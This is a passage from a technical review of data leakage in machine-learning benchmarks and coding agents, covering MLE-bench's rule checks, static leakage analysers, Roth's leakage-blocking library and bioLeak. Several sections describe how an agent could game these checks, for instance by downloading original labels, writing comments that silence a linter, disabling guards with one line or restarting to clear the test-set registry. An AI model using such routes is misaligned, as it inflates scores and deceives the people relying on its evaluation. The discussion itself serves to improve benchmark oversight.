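The researchers split the data at random for some competitions, but they held out whole patients for one on lung disease and the last seven days for one on fashion purchases. Holding out data this way prevents leaks between related records and across time, which a random split can cause.

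The agent's folder contains no labels for the 1,000 held-out dogs, but Kaggle's original training data include them. Anyone who downloads those data can match the photographs and find the answers. According to the prompt, the researchers made their own split because they lacked the original test labels. A capable agent could infer from this that the new test rows came from the original training data. In a few other competitions, such as one on detecting insults, the original test labels were public, and MLE-bench uses them for grading.

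### What the rules cover

MLE-bench's rules require a trained model to produce the predictions. An agent is not allowed to fill in the submission file from its own knowledge, because it might be recalling labels from its pretraining. It is also not allowed to look at other people's solutions. The agent can check a submission's format on a local server as often as it likes, but the server returns no score that the agent could use to infer labels.

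The prompt does not mention the original training data. An agent that downloaded them and trained on all 10,222 dogs would defeat the purpose of the test. It would still have trained a model and run it on the test set, as instructed, without viewing anyone's solution. Developers may also give agents internet access and are only asked to report it. As in LeakBench, whoever sets the task could add a sentence forbidding the use of the original data.

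### The log check

To find rule-breaking, Chan and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, a small language model, read the logs and code of every submission that won a medal. It answered three questions:

- Did the agent write the submission by hand, without using a model to make the predictions?
- Did it call another company's language model for help?
- Did it try to get data, code or other resources by unauthorised means?

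The checker flagged 14.1% of the medal-winning submissions from o1-preview, the strongest model tested, as written by hand. For Llama 3.1, it flagged 5.9% as written by hand and 11.8% as attempts to reach unauthorised resources. The checker never flagged a call to another language model. The researchers read the flagged cases and found that all were false alarms.

Reading only the flagged cases shows how often a flag is wrong, but not how many violations the checker missed. The researchers could have estimated this by planting violations and counting how many the checker caught, but they report no such test. The third question is also hard to answer reliably, because the prompt never lists the authorised resources.

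None of the questions covers features, preprocessing or the choice of validation rows, so the check could miss every kind of leak that MLE-STAR's checker looks for. It would also rarely catch the worst leaks, because it reads a log only if the model wins a medal, and a leak that ruins a model usually prevents that. For example, one of the 75 tasks is the competition on magnetic interactions between atoms, for which ADAPRA's reviewer added its rule against using components of the target. The data include a file of four terms that add up to the label, but only for the training molecules. A model that relied on these terms would fail in the test, like the one MLE-STAR built from "Transported", and win no medal.

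### The search for copied code

The other check uses Dolos, a program for detecting plagiarism in source code. It converts each script into tokens, leaving out the names of variables and functions so that renaming them does not hide a copy. It then fingerprints runs of 23 tokens and measures the share of fingerprints that two files have in common. Chan and colleagues compared each medal-winning submission with 50 top public notebooks from the same competition. The rules disqualify any submission with a similarity above 60% and require a person to review it. No submission exceeded the limit.

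This is fairly good evidence that the agents did not copy one of those notebooks wholesale. But an agent that copied half of a notebook and wrote an equal amount of its own code would score about 50% and pass. Code from a notebook outside the 50 would also pass. A method taken from a winner's forum post would pass too, because a prose description has no code to match. The researchers acknowledge that reused high-level strategies are hard to detect.

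### Two tests for memorised competitions

A language model's pretraining data may include the winning solutions. The model could then reproduce their methods without opening a web page, and nothing unusual would appear in the log. A model can also memorize the data themselves. In early experiments, Chan and colleagues gave GPT-4's base model the first few rows of Kaggle's well-known Titanic dataset, and it reproduced several more.

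To test whether such memories raised the scores, the researchers measured how familiar GPT-4o's base model was with each competition. They took the competition's main page and its five most popular discussion posts, which winners typically write, and calculated the average probability the model gave to each successive token. They found no correlation between this familiarity and the agent's performance.

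This test could miss a real effect if the most discussed competitions are also the hardest, because the extra difficulty could cancel out the help from memory. The test measures familiarity with the discussion, which is not the same as remembering the labels.

The other test changed the descriptions and kept the tasks the same. The researchers rewrote all 75 descriptions by hand, removing the competition's name, every mention of Kaggle and any text the agent did not need. GPT-4o, working in the AIDE agent, won medals in 8.4% of attempts with the rewritten descriptions and 8.5% with the originals. The standard errors were 1.0 and 0.6 points, so the difference is uncertain by about

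1.96 × √(1.0² + 0.6²) ≈ 2.3 points.

The rewriting could therefore have reduced GPT-4o's medal count by a quarter without the experiment detecting it. The rewriting also disguised the competitions poorly. The one rewritten description that the researchers print, for the task about atoms, still contains the original file names and the column name "scalar_coupling_constant". A model trained on a lot of text about this competition could probably recognise it from these names.

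Both tests examined a model from 2024, and the researchers do not guarantee that the results apply to later models. The best agent at the time, o1-preview with AIDE, won medals in 16.9% of attempts. By early 2026 the best rate was over 60%, according to *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026).

### Winning solutions that arrive as advice

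Newer agents can draw on more than what their language model learned in training. Some, such as MLE-STAR, search the web while they work. Others consult advice that their developers compiled from past competitions or that the agents collected in their own earlier runs. Jin and colleagues call such advice "insights" when it comes from tasks other than the one at hand. But the websites that these agents and developers use also hold the winning solutions to the benchmark's own tasks. The papers on MLE-STAR and a similar agent, MARS, do not report limiting the agents' searches to other competitions.

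Some developers exclude the benchmark's competitions from their sources by name, but this doesn't remove later editions of the same contest. Jin and colleagues give the example of two contests in the AI Mathematical Olympiad series. The second builds on the first, according to its description, and one of its gold-medal notebooks reuses code from the first contest's winner. An agent tested on the first contest could therefore find part of the winning solution in material about the second.

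This kind of leakage can inflate an agent's benchmark score even when the model it builds works. Suppose someone has published an excellent method for the bank's loan table, and the agent finds it. The method splits the data properly and ignores collection calls, so the resulting model will work on new applicants. But a benchmark that ranks agents would overrate this agent, which might do much worse on a table that nobody has written about. A leak inside the model, such as the use of collection calls, instead gives the bank a model that fails on new applicants.

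The two can also occur together. In most MLE-bench tasks, the new test rows come from the original competition's training data. If a winning team also published its trained model, an agent that downloaded it would have a model already fitted to the test labels.

Jin and colleagues built a separate benchmark to control where the advice comes from. They grouped 160 competitions into 12 fields and held out one competition from each field as a test task. The other 148 supplied the advice, and none of them could have been influenced by a test task. The program that compiled the advice could follow links, but a blacklist of 1,985 address patterns blocked material about the test tasks. The agent under test had no web search.

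The agent's average score rose from 0.302 to 0.676, an increase of 123.9%, when it could read the advice on demand. On this scale, 0 is the worst result on each task among the runs of the three main conditions and 1 is the best, so the percentage depends partly on how bad the worst run was. Scores improved on all 12 tasks, significantly on 11. Advice can therefore help a lot even when it contains nothing from the task's own winners. The experiment doesn't measure how much more an agent would gain from seeing the winning solution. It also doesn't remove what the language models learned in pretraining, though the runs with and without advice used the same model to build the solutions.

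Legitimate advice can even repair a leak inside a model, as one task shows. The agent had to forecast the electricity use and production of Estonian customers with solar panels. In one run without advice, it built features from readings as recent as two hours before the prediction, although the competition reveals those readings only two days later. The average error was 29.24 in validation and 234.15 in the test, where the agent's program filled the missing values with zeros.

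The advice came from competitions on subjects such as COVID-19 cases and retail sales, none about energy, and included a warning to use only readings old enough to be available. In a run that followed it, the validation error was slightly worse, at 31.91, but the test error was only 57.12. This agent made other changes too, including scaling its forecasts by the capacity of the solar panels, so fixing the leak probably accounts for only part of the improvement.

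### What happened to the leaderboard

The maintainers of MLE-bench stopped accepting new results on its public leaderboard, partly because of concerns about outside solutions. A later entry, warlockee's *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)* (2026), cites a notice of the pause dated 24 April 2026. The entry reports medals in 20 of the 22 easiest competitions, with one run of each.

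The entry also includes a signed declaration that the software around the agent did not pass it any signals from the held-out test set. warlockee mentions that another entry, Disarray, was disqualified for using such signals. The 2024 log check has no question about them, and comparing code with public notebooks would not reveal them. The declaration makes the rule explicit, but someone still has to inspect the software to confirm that the rule was followed.

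### 348 alarms and no leak

The false alarms in MLE-bench came from a language model that flagged too readily. A plain text search can produce far more, as happened in *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026). This benchmark has seven tasks in which an agent interviews a simulated business customer and then builds another agent, for example to check invoices. Before any scored run, the researchers checked whether evaluation material had reached the building agent. A program searched that agent's files, the record of its language-model calls and the event log for suspicious strings. They deliberately set it to raise too many alarms rather than too few.

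The search raised 348 alarms across the seven tasks, about 50 per task. People read each one in context and found no real leak. One cause of the false alarms was the phrase "ground truth", which agents often used for the answers to test cases they had made up themselves. At two minutes per alarm, reading them all would take nearly 12 hours. That may be acceptable once, before a benchmark opens, but a company that ran such a search on every agent session would need a lot of readers, and they might stop reading carefully after many false alarms.

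There may have been no real leaks because Srivastava and colleagues kept the evaluation data separate. The agent receives a copy of the task file that contains only approved fields, and the run stops automatically if that copy still contains a forbidden marker. The evaluation environment starts only after the agent's container has shut down. Because there were no real leaks, the 348 alarms can't be used to estimate how many leaks the search would catch. The search can find only leaks that contain one of its strings, so it would miss a test record that reached the agent in a renamed file without any of them, just as LeakBench's list of banned names missed renamed columns.

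## Static analysis that finds leakage in notebooks

The text search in *AppSci-Bench* looked for suspicious strings, so harmless phrases triggered it and a renamed file could escape it. Static analysis examines code without running it, and can trace which values each line uses and where they came from, whatever the programmer named them. In *Data Leakage in Notebooks*, Yang and colleagues built a static analyser that looks for leakage in notebooks, the documents in which data scientists usually write and run their Python code. It takes about three seconds per notebook.

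### How the analyser follows a table

The analyser traces every table through the script's assignments and function calls. At each operation, it has to determine whether information can pass from one row to another, so Yang and colleagues used the documentation of five popular Python libraries to label the functions by hand. Filling gaps with a fixed number handles each row separately, so no information passes between them. Computing a column's mean or choosing the most predictive columns combines many rows, so the result can carry information from any of them. Other functions make new rows out of old ones, for example to give a model more defaults to learn from.

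Next, the analyser finds the calls that train or score a model and traces their data back to the source. It has no access to the rows, so it uses heuristics to identify which tables share them. It treats the two parts of an ordinary split as independent unless an earlier step made new rows from old ones. It also needs a heuristic to distinguish validation data from final test data, because programmers use the same functions for both. It treats rows that the script scores once as test data and rows that it scores repeatedly as validation data.

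The analyser then looks for three patterns:

- **Overlap leakage:** a model trains on held-out rows, or on new rows made from them.
- **Preprocessing leakage:** the training data contain information that an operation on many rows took from held-out rows.
- **Multi-test leakage:** the script scores models repeatedly on the same rows and keeps no others for a final score.

Overlap and multi-test leakage are both forms of validation leakage.

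### One script with three leaks

The paper's worked example contains all three. With the bank's loans as the data, it runs as follows:

1. Load the features and labels of all 10,000 loans.
2. Measure how closely each column tracks default, and keep the better half of the columns.
3. Split the reduced table into training rows and test rows.
4. Train a linear regression on the training rows and score it on the test rows.
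5. Train a ridge regression on the whole reduced table and score it on the same test rows.
6. Keep the model with the higher score.

Step 2 combines all the rows, and its choice of columns affects the training table in step 3. The test rows come from the same original table, so the analyser finds a path from them into the training data and reports preprocessing leakage. In step 5, the ridge regression trains on the table the script took the test rows from, which is overlap leakage. Steps 4 and 5 score two models on the same rows, so the analyser reclassifies those rows as validation data. It finds no other test rows, so it reports multi-test leakage.

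The corrected script splits the table first, chooses columns from the training rows alone, and trains both models on those rows. It then scores the winner once on new test rows.

The leak in step 2 can be serious on its own. In another example, Yang and colleagues filled a table of 200 rows and 10,000 columns with random numbers, assigned random labels, and kept the 25 columns that best matched the labels before splitting the data into training and test sets. The model's accuracy was 76%, when it should have been 50%.

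### The sample behind the 92.9%

To measure the analyser's accuracy, the researchers drew 100 notebooks at random from GitHub and labelled the leaks by hand. The analyser failed on six because of syntax errors. It checked each of the other 94 for three leakage patterns, and 262 of the 282 results (92.9%) were correct.

That figure makes the analyser look more thorough than it is, because the correct answer was usually "no leak". A program that never raised an alarm would have scored 79% (223 of 282). *Data leakage detection in machine learning code* (Alturayeif and Hassine, 2025) reports an extreme case of this, in a language model trained to classify short pieces of code, few of which leaked. An early version was 92% accurate but found no leaks.

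Precision and recall are more informative. Of the analyser's 41 alarms, 40 were real (97.6% precision), but it found only 40 of the 59 leaks (67.8% recall). The true recall may be lower. One researcher labelled the notebooks, and a second reviewed only those where the labels differed from the analyser's output, which led to seven corrections. A leak that both the first researcher and the analyser missed would not have been counted.

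Six of the 19 misses involved libraries that the analyser did not cover. Three occurred because the script saved a model to a file and loaded it again, which broke the trace. A coding agent that prepares a table in one script and loads it in the next could break the trace the same way without meaning to.

A language model can read the code instead, though it makes a different mix of errors. In *scicode-lint* (Samonsau, 2026), a larger model wrote 66 questions about common mistakes, and a small model, Qwen3-8B, answered them for each file. On the hand-labelled notebooks, *scicode-lint* found every preprocessing leak, but about a third of its alarms were false. It found only 18% of the multi-test leaks and none of the overlap leaks.

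The question about scaling also includes an instruction for the model to excuse code whose comments call the practice intentional, so an agent could prevent a warning by writing such a comment. Comments don't affect an analyser that tracks how data flows through the code.

### Leaks in 107,603 notebooks

Yang and colleagues collected every notebook they could find in GitHub repositories created in September 2021 and kept the 107,603 that used a supported machine-learning library. They added notebooks from two Kaggle competitions in April 2022. People wrote this code before coding agents came into use. The table shows the percentage of notebooks in which the analyser reported each pattern:

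| Notebooks | Number | Preprocessing | Overlap | Multi-test | Any |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, all | 107,603 | 12.3 | 6.5 | 18.5 | 29.6 |
| GitHub, popular | 920 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 15.9 | 20.9 |
| GitHub, tutorials | 1,157 | 3.9 | 2.9 | 11.3 | 16.2 |
| GitHub, course assignments | 7,576 | 13.9 | 7.4 | 22.0 | 33.0 |
| Kaggle, most votes | 312 | 56.1 | – | – | – |
| Kaggle, most recent | 358 | 55.8 | – | – | – |

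The true share of GitHub notebooks with leakage is probably higher than 29.6%, because the analyser misses about a third of leaks. In the hand-labelled sample, 40 of the 100 notebooks had at least one leak, which is consistent with a rate of roughly 30% to 50%. However, some multi-test warnings are harmless because the programmer keeps a final test set outside the notebook.

These leaks are hard to spot by eye. On average, 293 lines of code separate the operation that causes a preprocessing leak from the point where the model trains.

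The Kaggle figures fit Ovcharenko and colleagues' suspicion that language models learned from Kaggle code to join training and test tables. But the figures come from only two competitions, and another tool gave a very different result. *An Abstract Interpretation-Based Data Leakage Static Analysis* (Drobnjaković, Subotić and Urban, 2024) presents an analyser meant to prove that a notebook has no leak. According to Alturayeif and Hassine, this analyser found 30 real leaks in 2,088 notebooks, or 1.4%. The two tools checked different notebooks against different rules, so neither result can be taken as the rate for Kaggle as a whole.

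A warning also doesn't mean the score is badly wrong. When Yang and colleagues removed leaks from some of the notebooks, accuracy often hardly changed. They could not test this systematically because public notebooks are often hard to rerun.

### The same code for a legitimate column and a leaking one

Suppose the bank's script loads a file of past loans, separates out the "defaulted" column, splits the rows, trains a model on all the other columns, and scores it once on the test rows. The analyser reports nothing, which is correct for these three patterns.

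That script would be identical in a legitimate case and a leaky one. In the legitimate case, "collection calls" stops at six months and the bank predicts at that point. In the leaky case, it runs to the day of export and the bank scores new applicants. The script doesn't show when the bank recorded the calls or when it needs the prediction. A provenance check can separate the two cases only because somebody has supplied those dates.

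Yang and colleagues left such columns out of their study for this reason. They also left out splits that ignore links between rows, such as those in a time series. The random splits of overlapping days in the Everesteer experiment would pass, because the analyser treats the parts of a split as independent.

Because the analyser ignores names, it can handle renamed variables, but it can also miss leakage that the names would reveal. *LeakageDetector* (AlOmar, DeMario and colleagues, 2025) mentions a model that predicts a person's yearly salary from a table that includes their monthly salary. Anyone who reads the two names can see the problem, but the analyser treats "monthly salary" like any other column.

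### Quick fixes, and whether they work

*LeakageDetector* adds the 2022 analyser to PyCharm, a Python editor. It highlights the leaking lines and offers a "quick fix" for each. For a preprocessing leak, the fix moves the split above the step that selects features and adds a note prompting the user to check the result. For a multi-test leak, it renames the test table at each use and prompts the user to load new data under each name.

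A user could load the same file several times under different names. The analyser would then probably treat the copies as unrelated tables, and the warning would disappear even though the test rows were the same and the leak remained. AlOmar and colleagues describe their fixes as a skeleton that the user has to complete.

*LeakageDetector 2.0* (Truong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) brought the tool to Jupyter notebooks in VS Code. The new version rewrites more of the code than the earlier version did and shows the user the change for approval. It can also send the problem to Copilot or Continue, which use language models to suggest a repair.

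Neither paper measures how often a fix is right. Both teams tried their tool on 31 files and took its detection accuracy from the 2022 study. Eight volunteers tested the first version and three students tested the second. They were mostly satisfied, though one user of the first version was less happy with the quick fixes. Their satisfaction is weak evidence that the fixes are right, because a user who can't spot a leak may not notice a bad fix either.

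Two of the three fixes that Truong and colleagues print for the example script are faulty. The preprocessing fix splits a table before the script creates it. It also assigns the results of the split in the wrong order, so the variable for the training labels would receive the test features. The multi-test fix reduces the new test rows to the selected columns, then scores the model on the unreduced rows. Both scripts would stop with an error, which is easier to notice than a leak.

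### Running the analyser on agents' code

Few studies have applied such tools to agents, partly because the code is hard to get. Ovcharenko and colleagues report that the MLE-bench team declined to release its agents' records, and that the developers of another agent system, AIRA-dojo, had not answered a similar request by late January 2026.

*ML2B* (Trofimova, Shamina and colleagues, 2025) ran the 2022 analyser on agents' code. The researchers gave agents 15 Kaggle competitions described in 14 languages and collected 2,520 submissions. The models were GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-120b, all now old. The analyser flagged fewer than 10% of the submissions. After the researchers dismissed 114 of the warnings as false alarms, about 4% of submissions remained flagged.

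This doesn't show that agents leak less than the people who wrote the notebooks. *ML2B* requires each submission to have separate functions for training, preparing the prediction data and predicting. The prediction data arrive only after training, so an agent can hardly scale the training and prediction data together. Notebook authors didn't have this restriction, and most agents in ordinary use don't either. So neither the 29.6% for notebooks nor the 4% can serve as an estimate for agents.

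Even within *ML2B*, the 4% may be too low. Trofimova and colleagues print three scripts, all of which train their models with LightGBM, a library the original analyser does not cover. Unless they added support for it, the analyser could not have recognised those training calls.

The researchers also dismissed 81 warnings about the training function because that function never receives the prediction data. This is a good reason to trust the benchmark's final score. But an agent may split the training data again inside the function to validate its own model, and a leak there would still inflate the validation score the agent sees.

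Repeated testing is even harder to find in agents' code. The analyser reads one script at a time, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it misses evaluations a programmer ran and then edited out. The script that an agent such as MLE-STAR delivers may score its model only once and contain no record of how many others the agent tried.

One of the printed scripts has a leak that fits none of the three patterns. The task was to predict the pressure in a ventilator at each moment of a breath. The agent joined the labels to the features and built new columns from the pressure at the two preceding moments, values that would not be available in real use. The leak involves only training rows, so no held-out data enters training. The format *ML2B* requires still exposed the leak, because the script crashed when it tried to build the same columns for the prediction data, which had no pressure column.

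## A library that refuses leaky operations

The ventilator script in *ML2B* crashed only by luck, but a workflow grammar that Roth released in March 2026 makes leaky code fail by design. The grammar is a small set of operations for building and testing a model, with rules on the order in which they can run and the data each can accept. Libraries for Python and R implement it. A static analyser can only warn about a leak while the script still runs, but these libraries raise an error before computing anything if a script breaks a rule, so there is no inflated score to report.

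### Eight operations and four rules

| Operation | What it does | What it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| `split` | Divides a table into training, validation and test rows | Any table |
| `cv` | Divides rows into cross-validation folds | Training rows, with or without validation rows |
| `prepare` | Fills gaps, scales and encodes columns | Training or validation rows |
| `fit` | Trains a model | Training or validation rows, or the output of `cv` or `prepare` |
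| `predict` | Applies a model | A trained model and any table |
| `evaluate` | Scores a model, as often as the user likes | A trained model and training or validation rows |
| `explain` | Shows which features matter to a model | A trained model |
| `assess` | Gives the final score | A trained model and unused test rows |

The grammar has four rules:

1. `assess` can run only once on each test set.
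2. Preprocessing comes after the split, and the library repeats it separately in each fold.
3. Each operation accepts only the right kind of input. For example, `evaluate` needs a trained model, and `fit` refuses test rows.
4. `fit` refuses any table that did not come from `split`.

Variants of `split` and `cv` keep rows in time order or keep all of one customer's loans together, but the user has to choose them. In the R version, the gap between training and validation rows defaults to zero and is measured in rows, not days. In a futures table with more than 20 instruments, a gap of 20 rows would cover less than one day.

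### The bank's loans, with and without an error

By default, `split` puts 60% of the rows in the training set and 20% in each of the others, which matches the bank's division of its 10,000 loans. A valid workflow runs as follows:

1. `split` returns 6,000 training rows, 2,000 validation rows and 2,000 test rows.
2. `fit` trains a logistic regression and a random forest on the training rows.
3. `evaluate` scores both on the validation rows, and the forest wins.
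4. `fit` trains a new forest on the training and validation rows together.
5. `assess` scores this forest on the test rows.

The example script from Yang and colleagues chose columns using all the loans and trained its second model on the whole table. With Roth's operations, the script stops at the second model, because `fit` has no record that the whole table came from `split`. If the programmer trains that model on the training rows instead, the script stops at the second `assess` with the message "test holdout already assessed".

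However, the library doesn't seem to block the leak from choosing columns using all the rows. Roth lists this mistake among the workflows the library rejects, because `fit` refuses unregistered data. But `split` accepts any table and registers whatever it returns, so if the columns are chosen before the split, the data is already registered when it reaches `fit`. Roth concedes that the library can't detect a column computed from the label before the split, and the same should be true of columns chosen using the label.

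### How the library recognises a table

When `split` runs, it computes a fingerprint, a short code calculated from a table's contents, for each table it returns and stores it in a registry with a tag such as "train" or "test". The guarded operations compute the fingerprint of any table they receive and look it up. An earlier version attached the tag to the table itself, but routine operations such as merging could silently remove it. With fingerprints, the library recognises the test rows even under another variable name. Tables with certain column types still escape the check without a warning, because the library can't fingerprint them.

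A table's fingerprint changes when its contents do, so if the bank adds a loan-to-income column to its training rows after the split, the new table should have no match in the registry and `fit` should reject it. The easiest way around this is to compute new columns before the split. That is harmless for loan-to-income, which uses one row at a time, but the library would also accept a postcode default rate computed over all 10,000 loans.

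After `assess` runs, the registry marks that test set as used and rejects any attempt to assess another model on it. The library also counts how often `evaluate` has used each validation set. This count is a rough measure of how much selection has taken place, and it never blocks a call.

### Ways to use the test data twice

The limit on `assess` is easy to get around, even by accident. `predict` accepts test rows any number of times, and the test table includes the label column. One line of ordinary code can compare the predictions with the labels and compute the test accuracy of every model the bank has trained.

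The Python package also has a `validate` function, which reports whether a model passes a threshold on the test data, such as accuracy above 85%. According to Roth's specification, `validate` bypasses the guard on `assess` and applies its own restrictions, but Roth does not describe a limit on repeated calls. Without one, 11 yes-or-no answers would reveal the exact accuracy on 2,000 test rows, because 2¹¹ (2,048) is more than the 2,001 possible counts of correct predictions.

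Roth acknowledges two other ways around the check. Splitting the same table again with a different random seed creates a new test set with a new fingerprint. On average, the bank would already have used 1,600 of the 2,000 loans in that set to build its model. Restarting the program empties the registry.

The R version may be weaker still. In its manual, Roth's *Supervised Learning with Mandatory Splits and Seeds*, `assess` raises an error if it runs more than once on the same model, whereas the grammar allows only one assessment per test set. If the manual is accurate, a loop could train fifty models and assess each one on the same test rows.

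### What each kind of leak cost

Roth's 29 experiments, which pair leaky runs with clean ones, show which leaks matter most. Roth sorts the leaks into four classes. Estimation leakage comes from fitting preprocessing on all rows, and selection leakage comes from choosing models by their held-out scores. Memorisation leakage comes from copied rows, and boundary leakage comes from a split that doesn't match how people will use the model.

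| Class | Leak | Mean inflation (ROC AUC points) | Would the library stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimation | Scaling fitted on all rows | 0.0 | Only if the user scales with `prepare` |
| Selection | Keeping the best of ten models by test score | 4.0 | Yes, if the user scores with `assess` |
| Selection | Reporting the best of ten random seeds | 4.5 | Yes, if the user scores with `assess` |
| Selection | Using test rows to decide when to stop training | 0.8 | Yes, if the user trains with `fit` |
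| Memorisation | Copying rare cases before the split, with 2,000 rows | 6.9 | No |
| Boundary | Splitting dated rows at random | 2.3 | Only if the user chooses the time-ordered split |

The last column is inferred from the library's specification, because the experiments all used scikit-learn instead. Copying rare cases, a common way to balance a table with few positive cases, inflated scores by 24.7 points with only 50 rows. The library gives no error if a programmer does this before calling `split`, even though copies of the same loan can end up in both the training and test rows.

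The selection figures are less exact than they look. With only one model available, Roth's leaky and clean procedures should have scored the same on average, because there was nothing to select. The leaky one scored 2.1 points lower. Roth attributes this to noise, but over 2,047 datasets the difference is about 25 standard errors from zero, so the procedures must differ in some other way. If the same offset applies with ten models, selection added about 6 points, not 4.0. The effect of picking the best random seed is also uncertain, since a second experiment found an inflation of only 1.6 points for the best of ten random-forest seeds. The main finding still looks sound, because inflation rose from 2.2 points with five models to 4.4 with nineteen.

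Roth split the datasets into two halves in advance, and the effects in one half also appeared in the other. Roth also recorded three predictions derived from the grammar. Choosing the best algorithm and choosing the best seed both inflated scores, as predicted. Stacking, which trains one model on the predictions of others, did not inflate scores, provided each of those predictions came from a model that had not trained on the row being predicted.

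Roth states that the library cannot block a feature that already encodes the target in the raw data. The bank's collection calls therefore pass every guard. The R version has a separate function, `ml_leak`, that checks for columns strongly correlated with the label, columns named after it, and rows shared by the training and test sets. This function might flag the collection calls, but only if somebody runs it.

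### scikit-learn's Pipeline

scikit-learn, a popular Python library, has long had a tool against preprocessing leakage. A Pipeline joins a series of transformations and a model into one object. In the bank's five-fold cross-validation, a Pipeline with a scaler learns the scale from 6,400 loans, applies it to the other 1,600, and starts again for the next fold. This protection covers only the steps inside the Pipeline. If the programmer scales the table first and passes in the result, scikit-learn raises no error. It also allows any number of Pipelines to be scored on the same test rows.

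Roth's library prepares data separately in each fold by default, so the programmer doesn't have to remember to ask for it. This matters mainly for target encoding and for choosing columns in wide tables, but `prepare` in the R version has no option for either. A programmer who needs them would probably compute them before the split when using Roth's library, but could have them refitted in each fold with a scikit-learn Pipeline. Scikit-learn, the older tool, may therefore protect the bank better against these two leaks.

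### Whether it matters who writes the code

epagogy, which distributes the Python version, advertises in *mlw* that the interface "makes leakage inexpressible" with "no discipline required". Roth is more careful in the paper. The guarantee there covers only a workflow that uses nothing but the eight operations, calls `split` once, runs in a single session, and adds no features by hand before the split. Within those limits, Roth predicts that it makes no difference whether a person or a language model wrote the code.

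That seems right for honest mistakes. If a language model copies a common bad habit and calls `evaluate` on the test rows, it gets the same error a student would. But a coding agent normally chooses which libraries to import, and most of the examples it learned from use other tools. Roth says that operations outside the grammar are not covered, and that static analysis can complement the library by examining arbitrary code. A static check could, for instance, reject any script that trains or scores a model with another library.

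An agent can also turn the guards off with one line. Roth compares this to "unsafe" blocks in the programming language Rust, which mark code that escapes the compiler's usual safety checks. A reviewer can search for that line, so it is easier to find than most leaks. The R package also has a function that checks a model's history, but Roth designed it to catch accidental self-deception "rather than adversarial tampering".

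Losing the registry between sessions is a bigger problem for agents than for people. A data scientist may work in one notebook all day, but many agents run each new script as a separate program. Each script would start with an empty registry, so an agent could assess a hundred models on the same test set without triggering an error. Roth acknowledges that agents called separately for each prompt need a record that persists across sessions, and leaves that to a separate paper.

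The error messages could lead an agent to hide a leak. Suppose it chooses columns using all the loans and passes the table to `fit` without splitting it. The library rejects the table with an instruction to split first. If the agent adds a call to `split` after the column selection, the script runs but the leak remains. The correct repair is to split before choosing the columns, but an agent trying only to get the script to run has no reason to prefer it.

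No experiment has yet shown how often any of this happens. Roth proposes comparing 25 students who use the library with 25 who use scikit-learn, and concedes that the grammar could be "correct but practically inert". Roth also develops and distributes the software, so an independent test would be more convincing. For agents, a company could get a stronger guarantee by running `split` and `assess` itself and giving the agent only the training and validation rows. The agent could then use any library without reaching the test labels, although the rows it receives would still include collection calls.

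### bioLeak: guarded folds, then tests for leakage

*bioLeak* (Korkmaz, 2026), an R package for biomedical data, combines prevention with checks on the finished model. The user specifies which rows belong together, such as those from one patient, laboratory batch or study. The package then splits the data accordingly and fits its preprocessing on the training rows of each fold.

Like Roth's library, it can't protect against leakage in data that the user has already processed. In Korkmaz's tutorial, 40 simulated patients have three measurements each, and the features are mostly noise. A guarded model had a ROC AUC of 0.54. Korkmaz then added a column with each patient's average outcome, computed before the split, and the same folds gave 0.92. Korkmaz and colleagues also acknowledge that *fastml*'s guarded folds have this limitation.

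The later checks can catch some of these leaks. One check is a permutation test, which shuffles the labels many times and compares the model's real score with its scores on the shuffled labels. If the real score is higher than nearly all the shuffled-label scores, the predictions contain information about the labels. But this is also true of any good model without a leak.

Korkmaz measured this problem on 9,000 simulated datasets. When the ordinary features carried no real information, the test detected a leaked patient average in 85% of runs with 100 rows and in all runs with 250. It detected a noisy copy of the label in every run at both sizes, and it raised false alarms in about 8% of clean runs. When the features did carry real information, it raised false alarms in 84% of clean runs, including all of those with 1,000 rows. The bank's legitimate columns do predict default, so the test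 would almost certainly flag its leak-free model too.

These simulations shuffled the labels but kept the model's predictions fixed. By default, the package refits the model after every shuffle. Refitting corrects the excess of false alarms on pure noise, but the simulations would have taken roughly 100 times as long. It would not solve the main problem, because a good model without leakage would still outperform versions refitted on shuffled labels.

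bioLeak therefore also scans the columns. One scan flags any column that predicts the label very well on its own, with a ROC AUC of at least 0.95. In simulations without real information, it found the noisy copy of the label in all 50 runs but never found the patient or batch averages. A second scan tests the columns jointly. It raised an alarm in 74% of leaky runs and 6% of clean ones, but once the features carried real information it flagged every clean run as well.

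Korkmaz also tried the package on 2,015 ovarian cancer samples from 14 studies, predicting whether patients would survive three years from the activity of 2,000 genes. Each version changed one thing:

| Version | ROC AUC |
|---|---|
| Hold out one study at a time, choose 100 genes in each fold | 0.610 |
| Use all 2,000 genes | 0.682 |
| Split the samples at random | 0.717 |
| Add three leaking columns | 0.810 |

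The first change is not a leak, so 0.072 of the total difference of 0.200 comes from a better choice of model. The permutation test could not tell the four versions apart because it gave all of them p = 0.002, the lowest value possible with 500 shuffles. The single-column scan missed the leaks too, even though one was the outcome with noise added. The joint scan did better, with p = 0.01 for the leaky version and 0.27 for the first.

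bioLeak can also measure the inflation directly by running a leaky and a guarded pipeline on the same folds. Over 20 repeats on the cancer data, the average difference was 0.180 (interval 0.172 to 0.186). But to build the guarded pipeline for this comparison, an analyst must already know which columns to leave out.

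## Automatic removal of suspicious columns in linked databases

An analyst has to find leaking columns before leaving them out, and finding them is harder when the data come from a whole database. The bank might keep loans, customers, payments and phone calls in four tables linked by customer and loan numbers, with the label in the loans table. In relational prediction, the model also takes inputs from the linked tables, so an automated pipeline may gather columns that no person has reviewed.

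*RelBench* (Robinson, Ranjan and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built from seven linked databases. One of them, from an app for planning social events, has 128 columns in five tables. Every row to predict has a prediction time, and the benchmark's software hides linked records created after it. This keeps records of later phone calls out of the model, but it does not catch values changed later in older records. Suppose the customers table holds a running total of collection calls. A customer's row created years before the loan would pass the filter, even though it contains today's total.

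In *RelAgent*, Huang, Tichelman and colleagues (2026) used a language model as a coding agent to write queries that compute features from linked databases. Its final programs for 32 tasks contained 264 queries, 44% of which joined two or more additional tables. The prompt included an instruction to use only records dated before the prediction time, and 73% of the queries filtered by a time interval. Most of the others read profile columns or computed totals without a time window. A date filter can't prevent leakage from a profile column that was updated after the prediction time.

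Benchmark designers often remove leaking columns by hand, which requires someone who knows the data. For example, *RelBench v2* (Gu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) dropped the text of a review when the task was to predict its rating.

### Predicting from labelled rows without retraining

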